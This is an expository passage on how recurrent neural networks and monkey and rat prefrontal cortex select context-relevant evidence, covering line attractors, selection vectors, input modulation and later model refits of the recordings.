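No animal had performed the moving-average task, so there were no brain recordings to compare with the network that learned it. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) used the same kind of search to find line attractors in a network trained on a task that monkeys had also learned. The researchers asked how the same sight can lead to different decisions depending on what matters at the moment. They found that irrelevant information reached the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and choice, contrary to a common view that the brain filters it out before it reaches the circuits that decide. They then used the network to work out how this information could have almost no effect on the decision.

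### The monkeys' task

Two macaque monkeys, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots for three quarters of a second. Some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and one colour was more common than the other. The direction of motion, the more common colour and the strength of both features varied at random from trial to trial. For monkey A, the three motion strengths averaged 5, 15 and 50 per cent, and the three colour strengths averaged 6, 18 and 50 per cent.

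The monkey kept its eyes on a small spot, whose shape and colour showed whether to judge motion or colour. A red target and a green target flanked the dots. In the motion context, the monkey earned a reward for looking at the target on the side towards which the dots drifted. In the colour context, it earned one for looking at the target that matched the more common dot colour. It had to wait 0.3 to 1.5 seconds after the dots vanished before moving its eyes. The targets swapped sides at random from trial to trial (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023, *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?*), so in the colour context a mostly red patch called for a look to the left on some trials and to the right on others.

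The results cover 163,187 trials from monkey A and 123,550 from monkey F. Both animals relied on the relevant feature and largely ignored the other one, even when it was strong.

Mante and colleagues recorded from the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and start eye movements, and from the area around it. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which combines the spikes of several neighbouring cells. They recorded most of these units in different sessions, so the population activity they describe is a composite of averages over many trials. It can't show how the state changed during any single trial.

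A typical neuron's activity reflected a mixture of the coming choice, the context, the motion and the colour, so Mante and colleagues studied the state of the whole population instead. They kept the 12 patterns of activity that accounted for most of the variation, then used regression to find four perpendicular directions in that reduced space that tracked choice, motion evidence, colour evidence and context. The average trajectories were reliable, as those from half of the trials explained 94 per cent of the variance in those from the other half.

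### Four features and three rejected models

The trajectories had four features that any model of the decision has to reproduce.

1. The state moved gradually along the choice axis while the dots were visible, in opposite directions for the two choices.
2. Motion and colour pushed the state away from the choice axis, so that it travelled in an arc. The arc was larger for stronger evidence, and it bent one way or the other depending on which choice the evidence favoured. It had closed by the time the dots vanished, whereas the movement along the choice axis remained.
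3. The choice, motion and colour axes pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts, and irrelevant evidence pushed the state about as far as relevant evidence did.
4. The trajectories for the two contexts ran through separate regions of state space.

Mante and colleagues compared these features with three existing ideas about how a brain could select the relevant input. Under early selection, a filter blocks the irrelevant input before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, and the relevant input pushes the state straight along the choice axis. However, the observed paths were curved, and the irrelevant input was clearly present in the prefrontal cortex. Strong irrelevant motion moved the state further along the motion axis than medium-strength relevant motion did, yet it hardly affected the monkeys' choices, while the medium relevant motion affected them a great deal.

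In the other two models, both inputs enter and context changes the angle between an input and the choice axis. In one, the motion input points along the choice axis when motion is relevant and at right angles to it when colour is. In the other, the input keeps its direction and the choice axis turns. Both models predict that some axis changes direction with context, but the recordings showed little sign of this. Mante and colleagues also simulated populations that followed each of the three models, and the same analysis gave recognisably different results for each.

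All three models assume that an input influences the decision to the extent that it pushes the state along the choice axis. In the recordings, however, the same input at the same angle to the same axis affected the choice in one context but not in the other.

In 2022 Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield seemed to contradict this when they re-examined the monkey data and reported that the prefrontal cortex did shrink the irrelevant signal. The two groups then resolved the disagreement in a joint note. The task links motion direction to eye movement, because rightward motion always calls for a look to the right, but it does not link colour to a side. Activity that encodes the coming eye movement therefore inflates the apparent motion signal when motion is relevant but not when it is irrelevant, so the irrelevant signal looks compressed by comparison. Flesch and colleagues report that simulated data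 with uncompressed inputs also looked compressed, and they conclude that the monkey recordings fit the original interpretation.

### The network and its two lines

Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do the task, instead of designing a fourth model by hand, and then examined how the network did it. Every unit received a motion input, a colour input and two context inputs, one set to 1 and the other to 0. At each time step, the simulation drew noisy motion and colour inputs from normal distributions whose means were the strengths of the evidence on that trial. Training started from random weights and used a single output, a weighted sum of the units' activities. At the end of the stimulus, this output had to be +1 if the relevant evidence favoured choice 1 and −1 if it favoured choice 2. Training did not specify how the network should reach that output.

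After training, the output was essentially a running total of the relevant input, up to a limit, and the irrelevant input did not affect it. The network's trajectories also had the four features of the monkeys' activity. The match in how strongly the two inputs are represented is less informative than the other matches, because the sensory inputs entered through fixed weights and the context inputs could not weaken them before they entered the network. The more informative result is that the network could solve the task under this restriction.

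Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points with the sensory inputs off and one of the context inputs on. In each context they found many fixed points, arranged roughly in a line along the choice axis. The two lines are in separate parts of state space and never exist at the same time, because switching the context input removes one set of fixed points and creates the other. At each point, one eigenvalue of the Jacobian is close to zero, with an eigenvector that points towards the neighbouring fixed points, and all the others have strongly negative real parts. Each line ends in two fully stable states, where the output is +1 and −1, which is why the running total has a limit.

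While the dots are on, the network's state moves parallel to the line attractor, at a distance proportional to the average strength of the evidence. It returns to the line when the input ends.

### The selection vector

The line explains how the network stores its running total but not how it selects which input to add. Mante and colleagues placed the network at a fixed point, delivered a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour, and tracked the state. A motion pulse at first moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. In the motion context, the state then moved further in the same direction as it relaxed. In the colour context, it returned roughly to its starting point. Colour pulses showed the reverse pattern. The linearized network followed almost the same paths as the full one, so linear algebra is enough to explain them.

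The linearized dynamics are dx/dt = A x, where x is the displacement from the fixed point. The eigenvector ρ points along the line and has eigenvalue zero, so Aρ = 0. The selection vector s is the left eigenvector for the same eigenvalue, so sA = 0. By convention, ρ has length 1 and s is scaled so that s·ρ = 1.

Pagan, Tang and colleagues, in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, a later study of rats, derive what happens after a pulse i. The pulse puts the state at x = i. From then on,

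d(s·x)/dt = (sA)·x = 0

so s·x keeps the value s·i that it had just after the pulse. Meanwhile every other component of the state dies away, and the state comes to rest on the line at some point cρ. There s·x equals c, because s·ρ = 1. Therefore

c = s·i

The pulse first moves the state a distance ρ·i along the line. The state then moves at right angles to s until its total displacement along the line is s·i.

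A system with two variables shows the difference. Let the line run along ρ = (1, 0), and let a motion pulse be (1, 1) and a colour pulse (1, −1). In the motion context, let

A = [[0, 1], [0, −1]], with selection vector s = (1, 1)

and in the colour context

A = [[0, −1], [0, −1]], with selection vector s = (1, −1)

Multiplying s by A from the left gives (0, 0) in both contexts, as it should. The second variable decays as dx₂/dt = −x₂ in both contexts. The first follows dx₁/dt = x₂ in the motion context and dx₁/dt = −x₂ in the colour context. The table shows the response to a single pulse, starting from (0, 0).

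| Context | Pulse | State just after the pulse | After one time constant | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | (1, 1) | (1.63, 0.37) | (2, 0) |
| Motion | Colour | (1, −1) | (0.37, −0.37) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Motion | (1, 1) | (0.37, 0.37) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Colour | (1, −1) | (1.63, −0.37) | (2, 0) |

Each pulse first moves the state by exactly 1 along the line. The relaxation then doubles that movement if the pulse is relevant and cancels it if it is not. Measuring only the initial push along the line would therefore wrongly suggest that the two inputs count equally.

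If motion favours choice 1 and colour favours choice 2, the combined pulse is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). This pulse does not move the state along the line, but the state then drifts to 2 in the motion context and to −2 in the colour context.

The example also accounts for the arcs. In the motion context, a steady colour input that adds (1, −1) per time constant moves the state to (1, −1). The state stays there until the input ends, then returns to (0, 0). A steady motion input in the same context holds x₂ at 1 while x₁ grows by 2 per time constant. Both inputs therefore hold the state the same distance from the line, but only the relevant input, motion, moves it along the line.

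None of this would work if A were symmetric, because the left and right eigenvectors would coincide, as they do in the two-unit integrator described earlier, and both pulses in the example would end at 1. There is no reason for a trained network to be symmetric, and Pagan and colleagues warn against building intuitions on the symmetric case. In one set of their examples, the input is always (1, 0.8) and the line lies about 6, 39 or 84 degrees from it. With a suitable selection vector, the state ends up 0.2 along the line in every case.

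In the trained network, the selection vector pointed in nearly the same direction at every fixed point on a given line, so the network selected its inputs in the same way whatever the running total. The vector was aligned with the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one. Seung's work on eye position had already described selection vectors for a single line attractor. Mante and colleagues added one network that changes its selection vector when the context changes.

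The network does this without changing any weights. The context input shifts the resting states to another part of state space, where the units sit at different points on their response curves. The Jacobian depends on the slopes of those curves, so it changes too.

One part of the 2013 conclusion depends on the choice of coordinates. A network can be described by its units' activations, before the response curve, or by their firing rates, after it. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*, show that some effects of context are easy to see in only one of these descriptions. Mante and colleagues linearized the activations, where the input vector is the same in every context by construction, so any effect of context had to appear in the selection vector. In firing rates, the slopes of the response curve also multiply the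 input, so the input vector can change with context too. Both linearizations describe the same motion. When Pagan, Tang and colleagues used firing rates, they found that networks of this type still relied mostly on changes in the selection vector, although other mechanisms became visible.

### Where the network and the monkeys differ

In the monkeys, the motion and colour signals faded while the dots were still on screen, but in the network they lasted as long as the input did. Mante and colleagues suggest that the input to the prefrontal cortex weakens once the animal has reached a decision. That would explain the fading, but their model doesn't include this weakening.

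The monkeys' activity also drifted towards one end of the choice axis whatever the evidence, though less in monkey A than in monkey F. Mante and colleagues relate this drift to an urgency signal, a steady push that makes sure the animal decides before time runs out. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* reports a further departure from movement along a line, in which prefrontal activity went through an early phase of linear accumulation and then a phase of rotation.

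The colour signal in monkey F is the weakest part of the evidence. Colour evoked a pattern of activity in this animal that closely resembled the pattern for a choice, as early selection predicts. Colour also had a weak effect along a separate colour axis in both contexts, which early selection does not predict. Mante and colleagues say that they can neither accept nor reject early selection for this signal. Their evidence against the three older models therefore comes from both monkeys for motion but only from monkey A for colour.

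The recordings also don't show whether the monkeys' brains contain a line of resting states. The study found the line in the trained network and did not test whether the monkeys' neural activity returned to its course after being pushed off it. *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* fitted a different network directly to prefrontal recordings from the task and found a grid of fixed points instead of a single line.

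### When training does not produce a line

Mante and colleagues trained two more networks with the same architecture, and neither formed a line attractor.

One of the networks, trained with only strong evidence and no internal noise, formed a saddle point in each context, between the two stable choice states. The only slow points were close to the saddle. Once the evidence pushed the state off the saddle, the state moved quickly to one of the choice states, so trials with strong and weak evidence for the same choice ended in the same place. In the original network, they ended at different places along the choice axis.

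The reason lies in what the training rewarded. In a stream of 100 samples, each with a mean of 0.1 in favour of the correct choice and random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of one sample is right 54 per cent of the time and the sign of the sum of all 100 is right 84 per cent of the time. A network trained with such noise therefore gains a lot of accuracy by weighting all the samples equally, which requires it to hold its running total steady between them. If the total instead grew by 5 per cent at each step, as it would near a saddle, the earliest samples would dominate and accuracy would fall to about 74 per cent. Without noise, one sample is enough and a network that amplifies it loses no accuracy, so training does not push the dynamics to be flat along the choice axis.

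The other variant was trained to imitate a process with an urgency signal. It had to reproduce the accumulating evidence throughout the stimulus, whereas the original network only had to produce a correct output at the end. The evidence was for one side of a race between the two choices, in which the urgency signal, a constant push towards a decision boundary, adds to the sensory evidence. After training, the network had a single stable fixed point in each context, at the boundary, and a curve of slow points leading to it. Mante and colleagues do not count this curve as even an approximate line attractor, because the state drifted strongly along it, although a search with a loose cut-off would find a row of slow points. Trials that ended in choice 1 converged on the fixed point, while trials that ended in choice 2 stopped at different places depending on the strength of the evidence.

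Let c be the state's position along the slow direction. Then one term separates the three networks, at least away from the ends:

- original network: dc/dt = s·i
- network trained without noise: dc/dt = k c + s·i, with k > 0
- network trained with urgency: dc/dt = g + s·i, with g a constant push

The term s·i appears in all three networks, and the selection vector picks out the relevant input and excludes the other whether or not the state stays still along the slow direction. This explanation of input selection therefore does not depend on a line attractor, and Mante and colleagues state that near-perfect integration is not a core feature of the mechanism. This matters for interpreting the monkeys' recordings, because adding urgency to a standard model of evidence accumulation produced a similar asymmetry between the two choices, which suggests that the animals' dynamics were closer to a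 curve along which the state drifts than to a line on which it stays still.

Even in a network trained in the usual way, the dynamics may be less like a line attractor than a set of fixed points suggests. Marraffa and colleagues took a 100-unit network that had learned this task and reduced it to a single variable. With the sensory inputs off, they found a stable fixed point near the state where each trial begins, along with the two choice states. Nearby states fall quickly onto a one-dimensional slow manifold and then move slowly along it towards the fixed point, and they argue that earlier work had described this slow movement as a line attractor. With the relevant input on, the network had two stable choice states and one unstable point between them, much like the network trained without noise. The evidence shifts the unstable point along the manifold, so that the starting state lies on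 the side that leads to the correct choice.

This differs from the 2013 account mainly when weak evidence stops early. A line attractor would hold the partial total, whereas the network of Marraffa and colleagues would slowly lose it and return to the fixed point near the start. If the evidence is steady for the whole trial, the two accounts agree, because a line attractor with stable ends would also carry the state to one end. Marraffa and colleagues also object that the direction in which an input pushes the state along the manifold doesn't determine the choice, and in one of their cases the push pointed the wrong way. This doesn't count against the selection vector, because the initial push along the line was already a poor guide to the outcome in the 2013 account.

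Other networks show the same dependence on training. In *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (2026), the networks had to predict which state would come next. Standard training evaluated them only for a short time after the input, so it did not favour lasting memories. The networks reached high accuracy without forming stable attractors. The input triggered a brief burst of activity at the right location, which satisfied the training objective and then died away.

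Noise can also move the fixed points. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) studies networks in which noise enters each unit before its response curve. Near a sharp threshold, upward fluctuations get through and downward ones do not, so noise raises the unit's average output. Fixed points close to such a threshold therefore shift with the noise level. The networks performed best near the noise level they were trained with, even compared with lower noise, and this was also true of networks that keep track of position. Fixed-point searches normally switch the noise off, so in these networks they can find resting states in slightly different places from the ones the network uses during its task. The effect may be smaller in networks with smooth response curves, such as the one that Marraffa and colleagues analysed.

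## Other mechanisms for context-dependent choice

Mante and colleagues based their explanation on networks with one architecture, and another architecture might have solved the same task differently. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained thousands of networks to examine this possibility (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019).

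The networks had four architectures. One was the plain recurrent network described so far. The other three (the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM) add gates, learned signals that control how much of its old state the network keeps at each step. Each architecture was trained with two response curves, three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, for a total of 96 combinations. Each combination was trained from 30 random starts, giving 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, the sine wave, and a version of the context-dependent choice in which the network received two noisy streams for 30 steps and had to report the running total of the stream that the context input selected.

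To compare the geometry of two networks' activity, they looked for linear maps that made the two sets of activity as correlated as possible. Networks with the same architecture or the same response curve clustered together in all three tasks. This measure was a poor guide to function, because a trained network could resemble an untrained one more closely than it resembled a trained network with a different response curve.

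The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the flip-flop task, they released each network 100 times from near each fixed point and recorded where it went. The resulting maps of which points lead to which were very similar across architectures. The method can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so they left out those with a different number, less than a tenth of the total. In the choice task, every architecture produced an approximate line attractor in each context, though the arrangement of points along the line depended somewhat on the response curve.

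The line attractors also differed in how they held the total. The plain networks used a single eigenvalue near 1 (the discrete-time value for a lasting memory), while the gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over many directions.

The agreement on line attractors partly reflects the training target, which rewards a steady running total. Two of the three networks that Mante and colleagues trained did not form one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also counted very slow points as fixed points, and they did not examine whether context changed the inputs or the recurrent dynamics.

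### A task built from pulses

Pagan and colleagues addressed that last question by training rats on a task modelled on the monkeys' task but built from separate pulses of evidence. Each trial began with a cue for the context. The rat then kept its nose in a central port for 1.3 seconds while it heard about 40 short tones per second, each from the left or right speaker and with a low or high pitch. In the location context, the rat had to turn to the side that had played more tones. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The context stayed the same for at least 30 trials, and trained rats adjusted within four trials of a switch.

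The tones came at random times, and the experimenters knew exactly when each one arrived, so they could estimate how a single pulse changed the neural activity. Isolating one piece of evidence is much harder with the dots shown to the monkeys, which gave a continuous stream.

They recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats over 199 sessions. Of these, 3,285 came from the frontal orienting fields of five rats, a region that may correspond to the monkeys' frontal eye field, and 210 came from the medial prefrontal cortex of the other two. Two rats supplied 82 per cent of the neurons, and one supplied only 54 neurons. Silencing the frontal orienting fields in three further rats impaired their performance, so the region contributes to the task.

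The averaged activity resembled the monkeys'. Irrelevant evidence reached the frontal cortex, and choice-related activity moved along a nearly straight line while the tones played. The line's direction differed between contexts by only 1.6 degrees on average.

### Three ways for context to act

As the previous section showed, a pulse that pushes the state by i moves it a final distance s·i along a line attractor, where s is the selection vector. A pulse should therefore have a larger s·i when its feature is relevant than when it is not:

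Δ(s·i) = s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr > 0

Let Δs and Δi be the differences between the two contexts, relevant minus irrelevant, and let s̄ and ī be the averages. Then s_rel = s̄ + ½Δs and s_irr = s̄ − ½Δs, and the same holds for i. When these are substituted and multiplied out, the terms s̄·ī and ¼Δs·Δi cancel, which leaves

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

Pagan and colleagues then split Δi into a part parallel to the line, Δi∥, and a part at right angles to it, Δi⊥:

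Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi∥ + s̄·Δi⊥ + Δs·ī

Each term describes a way for context to act:

- **Direct input modulation**, s̄·Δi∥: context changes how far the pulse itself pushes the state along the line.
- **Indirect input modulation**, s̄·Δi⊥: context changes the push away from the line, and the relaxation back to the line turns this into a difference along it.
- **Selection vector modulation**, Δs·ī: context changes the recurrent dynamics, so the same push relaxes to a different place.

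The direct term, s̄·Δi∥, simplifies to ρ·Δi, where ρ is the unit vector along the line, because s·ρ = 1 by convention in both contexts. It is the difference between the two contexts, measured along the line, at the moment the pulse arrives. The other two terms contribute only afterward, as the state relaxes.

The two-variable system from the previous section can illustrate all three. The line again runs along (1, 0), and the second variable decays with a time constant of 1. The last three columns of the table give the position along the line when the pulse is relevant minus the position when it is irrelevant.

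| Mechanism | Push i, relevant / irrelevant | Selection vector s, relevant / irrelevant | Difference at once | After one time constant | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1) / (−1, 1) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 0 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Selection vector modulation | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | 0 | 1.26 | 2 |
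| One quarter direct, three quarters selection vector | (1, 1) / (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.45 | 2 |

All four systems ignore the irrelevant pulse and give the relevant one the same weight. Direct input modulation produces its full effect immediately. Indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation produce exactly the same movement along the line, so we cannot distinguish them by observing that movement.

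If context changes the selection vector, it must act on the circuit that makes the decision, whereas a change to the input could happen in sensory areas or on the pathways that lead from them. Early selection, the filter that Mante and colleagues rejected, is the special case in which i_irr = 0, and it can count as direct modulation, indirect modulation or both.

The formula also shows that the strength of a sensory signal is a poor guide to its influence. With s = (1, 1), a push of (0.5, 0.5) moves the state by 1, while a push of (2, −2), which is four times as long, moves it by 0. So finding that a signal is weaker when it is irrelevant doesn't show that the brain filters it out, and finding that it stays strong doesn't rule out a change in the input.

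This argument assumes a line attractor. The formula s·i depends on an eigenvalue of zero, and the decomposition describes only how the inputs reach the line. Splitting the input change into direct and indirect parts also assumes that the line points in the same direction in both contexts. Pagan and colleagues add a fourth term for lines that rotate between contexts, as one study of monkey parietal cortex reported for the choice axis.

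### What the pulses showed

To apply the test to the rats, Pagan and colleagues estimated each neuron's average response to a pulse over the following 0.65 seconds, separately for each feature and context. They projected the population's response onto the choice axis, subtracted the response when the feature was irrelevant from the response when it was relevant, and fitted a straight line to the difference. A slope near zero indicates mostly direct modulation, and a steep slope indicates that the effect of context builds up gradually. In artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew, the slope reliably tracked the share of direct modulation.

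The rats differed widely, although all of them performed well. Even within one animal, the slope for location did not predict the slope for frequency.

This variation should affect behaviour. If the rat reads its choice from the state's position on the line at time T, a pulse at time t has had T − t seconds to take effect. With direct modulation, context changes the weight of early and late pulses equally. With either of the slower mechanisms, the state has no time to relax after a pulse just before T, so context should change the weight of late pulses less than that of early ones. The way an animal weights pulses over time should therefore match its neural response.

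Pagan and colleagues tested this by measuring the neural slope from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slope from pulses in the second half. The two slopes correlated at −0.73 across both features of the seven rats, in the predicted direction. For each feature alone the correlation was −0.71, which is weak evidence with only seven animals. The combined result is more persuasive because neither slope showed any relationship between location and frequency, and because the two slopes came from different pulses.

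The correlation supports the idea that the rats read their choices from a slow direction in state space, but it doesn't require a true line of resting states. A state that leaked back with a time constant of 5 seconds would lose only about 12 per cent of a pulse's effect in the 0.65 seconds that the experimenters tracked it.

The test also can't separate indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation in a rat, because the selection vector can't be observed directly. If the recurrent dynamics of some rats were faster than the 20-millisecond time bins, a change in those dynamics would look like a change in the input.

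### Why training favours one corner

The shares of the three terms add up to 100 per cent, so Pagan and colleagues plot each network as a point in a triangle with a pure mechanism at each corner. They trained 1,000 networks of 100 units from different random starting weights. Most ended up near the corner for selection vector modulation, as the 2013 network did.

They then built networks at any chosen point in the triangle by taking a trained network and changing its input weights but not its recurrent weights. The sensory inputs are zero between pulses, so changing their weights does not affect the resting states or the selection vectors. The effective push of a pulse is its input weights multiplied by the slopes of the units' response curves, which differ between contexts. By choosing input weights that lined up with one term of the decomposition and were orthogonal to the others, they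 could obtain any mixture. A further condition ensured that the network ignored the pulse in the irrelevant context.

These engineered networks also performed the task well, and their averaged trajectories looked like those of the rats and monkeys. The match between a trained network and brain recordings, which made the 2013 explanation attractive, is therefore not enough to establish selection vector modulation. Training produced one of several solutions that fit the data equally well, and the rats' varied slopes suggest that brains use a wider range of them. The 1,000 networks all had the same architecture and training procedure, though, so other kinds of training may not produce the same clustering.

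Restricting a network's connections can force it to solve the task in a different way. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) trained networks on the pulse task with a recurrent weight matrix of rank one, J = m nᵀ/N, where N is the number of units and m and n each contain one number per unit. The feedback in such a network is always the pattern m, scaled in proportion to a weighted sum of the firing rates with weights n.

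These networks learned the task, but the selection vector did not change with context. When the dynamics are written in terms of firing rates, the linearized feedback matrix is D m nᵀ/N, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes of the response curves. Multiplying this matrix from the left by any row vector gives a multiple of nᵀ, so the selection vector, a left eigenvector, must point along n. Since n consists of fixed weights, the selection vector cannot change with context. Context can still change D, which scales the sensory inputs, so only input modulation is possible.

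When the same network is described in terms of activations, its selection vector lies along D n, which does change with context, so here too the name of the mechanism depends on the choice of coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues also designed by hand a rank-three network that used only selection vector modulation and had one additional dimension of feedback for each sensory input. From this difference, they derived signatures of selection vector modulation to look for in single neurons and whole populations. The averaged activity of the rank-one networks still clearly represented the irrelevant input, which again shows that a visible irrelevant signal doesn't rule out input modulation.

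### Refitting the monkeys' recordings

The trained networks above all learned the task without neural recordings. Other researchers fitted models directly to the monkey data from 2013, and their results raise doubts about both the line attractor and how inputs reach it.

Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, let each task variable occupy several directions in state space, whereas the 2013 analysis gave each one a single axis. Every variable needed at least two directions, and at least three in monkey A. For motion, colour, choice and context, activity first moved outward along one axis, then began to rotate into others about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the dots appeared. The rotation was less consistent for colour in monkey F.

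This changes one of the discrepancies between the monkeys and the 2013 network. The motion and colour signals persisted throughout. They seemed to fade along a single axis because they had moved into other directions, so weakening inputs are not needed to explain the fading.

The choice was predictable with more than 95 per cent accuracy about 300 to 350 milliseconds after the dots appeared, around when the rotation began. Aoi and colleagues suggest that the start of the rotation marks the moment the animal commits to a decision. If so, the prefrontal cortex may accumulate evidence for less than half of the 750 milliseconds of dots, and a line attractor would need to hold the total only for that time. Aoi and colleagues consider the 2013 mechanism consistent with the early phase but unable to explain the rotation on its own. Because the recordings are pooled across sessions, they can't show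 when the animal decided on any single trial.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to the same recordings. In simplified form, the models are

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

where x is a hidden state with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, u is the motion and colour input, A gives the recurrent dynamics, and B sets how the inputs enter. A further matrix converts x into the recorded firing rates. The fitting procedure estimated the inputs too, instead of assuming them. In one class of model, A could differ between the contexts while B stayed the same, as in the 2013 network. In another, B could differ while A stayed the same.

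The two classes predicted held-out conditions equally well. Models in which both A and B changed did no better, and models in which neither changed, so that only the starting state differed, did much worse. The best models reproduced 27 per cent of the variance in unsmoothed single-unit averages. A more flexible model that was not limited to linear dynamics did little better, which suggests that the linear constraint does not account for most of the unexplained variance.

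In the models with a changing B, the irrelevant input was weaker than the relevant one by only 38 per cent for motion and 22 per cent for colour, and its direction changed slightly. These changes were enough to produce the context-dependent choice, and they fell within the range of some effects of attention measured in sensory areas. The averaged trajectories looked about the same for the two classes of model, so the qualitative comparison made in 2013 could not have distinguished them.

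The fits support part of the line attractor account. The slowest mode had an eigenvalue of about 0.98 in the models with a changing B. In those with a changing A, it was about 0.96 in the motion context and 0.99 in the colour context. At 50 milliseconds per step, these give time constants of about 2.5, 1.2 and 5 seconds, so a stored value would keep 74, 54 or 86 per cent of its size over the 750 milliseconds of dots. Storage in the motion context therefore looks distinctly leaky in the models with a changing A. However, the eigenvalues varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between fits, so nearly perfect storage can't be ruled out.

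The models also had far more slow modes than a line attractor would. In models with 16 or 18 dimensions, roughly 6 to 10 modes (35 to 55 per cent) had time constants above 224 milliseconds. Evidence first entered rotating modes that decayed within about 140 to 224 milliseconds, and later appeared in slower modes that hardly rotated. The direction of this later evidence lay close to the choice axis identified in 2013, at an average angle of 18 degrees.

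Soldado-Magraner and colleagues place the rotation early in the trial, and Aoi and colleagues place it late. However, Aoi and colleagues describe the path of the activity, which can curve because inputs push it or because it passes from one mode to another, whereas Soldado-Magraner and colleagues estimate the recurrent dynamics after accounting for inputs. In their models, the late dynamics rotate little. Both groups agree that a single line with fixed inputs is too simple to explain the recordings.

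To check whether linear models would find extra slow modes in any nonlinear system, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues applied the same procedure to a trained network. They found fewer slow modes than in the monkey data, 20 to 22 per cent, and no separate phases of integration, so the fitting probably did not produce the extra complexity in the monkeys. But both classes of model fitted the trained network equally well, although its input weights were the same in both contexts, so a good fit can't identify the mechanism. The models with a changing B needed unusually many dimensions and extreme amplification to fit the network, which may be a sign of the wrong mechanism. Neither class needed these to fit the monkey data.

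The 2020 preprint *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, by Cohen, Aoi, DePasquale and Pillow, departs further from the 2013 account. They trained a nonlinear network, with one unit for each recorded neuron and sensory noise that depended on stimulus strength, to reproduce both the monkeys' choices and the neurons' responses. Like the monkeys, the network kept both relevant and irrelevant information, but its fixed points formed a grid across the stimulus conditions instead of a line.

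This result is hard to compare with the others. Mante and colleagues found their line with the sensory inputs turned off. A steady stimulus can move or remove fixed points, so a grid found across stimulus conditions need not contradict a line found without stimuli. Fitting a model can also turn a continuum into separate points, as happened with Zhao and Park's fitted ring. Still, the grid shows that a model can match both behaviour and recordings without a line attractor.

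### A slow curve in place of the line

Marraffa and colleagues found a slow manifold in place of the line. It keeps roughly the same shape when the stimuli turn on or off, but the motion along it changes. With the stimuli off, states approach the stable point near the start most slowly along this manifold. With the relevant stimulus on, it is the unstable manifold of the fixed point between the two choices, made up of the paths along which states leave that point.

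A simple equation with a similar arrangement shows the difference from a line attractor:

dc/dt = −c (c² − 0.04)(c² − 1) + input

Without input, the stable points are at c = 0 and c = ±1, separated by unstable points at c = ±0.2. An input of 0.05 for 2 units of time moves the state from 0 to about 0.1. When the input stops, the state returns slowly to 0 and the evidence is lost. If the input lasts 6 units, the state reaches about 0.3, beyond the unstable point, and then continues to the choice at 1 without further evidence. A line attractor would hold the state at 0.1 or 0.3 indefinitely.

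When a steady input is strong enough, the stable point in the middle merges with one of the two unstable points and both disappear. The sign of the input determines which unstable point remains between the choices. Marraffa and colleagues report the same dependence on sign in the trained network.

The slow manifold also doesn't need the precise tuning that a line attractor requires. A small change in the weights only bends the manifold, because states approach it much faster than they move along it.

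Marraffa and colleagues analysed a single 100-unit network trained on this task, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate lines in a large population of networks. The larger study's results fit either a line attractor or a slow manifold, because a search that accepts slow points would find a row of them in both cases. The decomposition by Pagan and colleagues remains valid for a slow manifold. Near the stable point, the slowest eigenvalue is close to zero, so s·i gives the correct displacement until the slow motion along the curve becomes noticeable.

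### Experiments that would separate the accounts

To distinguish a line attractor from a slow curve, an experimenter could give a little evidence early in the trial and then continue with a neutral stimulus for a second or more. On a line attractor, the partial total would stay constant. On the curve described by Marraffa and colleagues, a small total would shrink and a larger one would grow into a choice. In a network with a few separate resting states, different totals would settle at the same few values. The rats' task gives little information about this because its pulses were only about 25 milliseconds apart on average, and neither does the monkeys' task give much, because the evidence was steady throughout the 750 milliseconds.

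Distinguishing a change in recurrent dynamics from a change in inputs requires a different kind of intervention. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated a brief push to prefrontal activity at the start of the dots, along the directions in which the recorded activity varied most. Pushes in several of these directions grew before fading in models with a changing A, but faded from the start in models with a changing B. This difference held across 100 fits of each class, and models in which both A and B changed fell in between. Briefly removing the motion or colour signal from the dots would be easier, but in simulations it produced only small differences between the classes.

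Experimenters could also try to estimate the selection vector in each context. This would separate indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, which the pulse test can't do. Pagan and colleagues think it will take simultaneous recordings from large populations and newer methods for inferring single-trial dynamics. Experimenters would need to make the estimate separately for each animal, because rats that performed equally well gave different results.

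## Networks that judge the sentiment of written reviews

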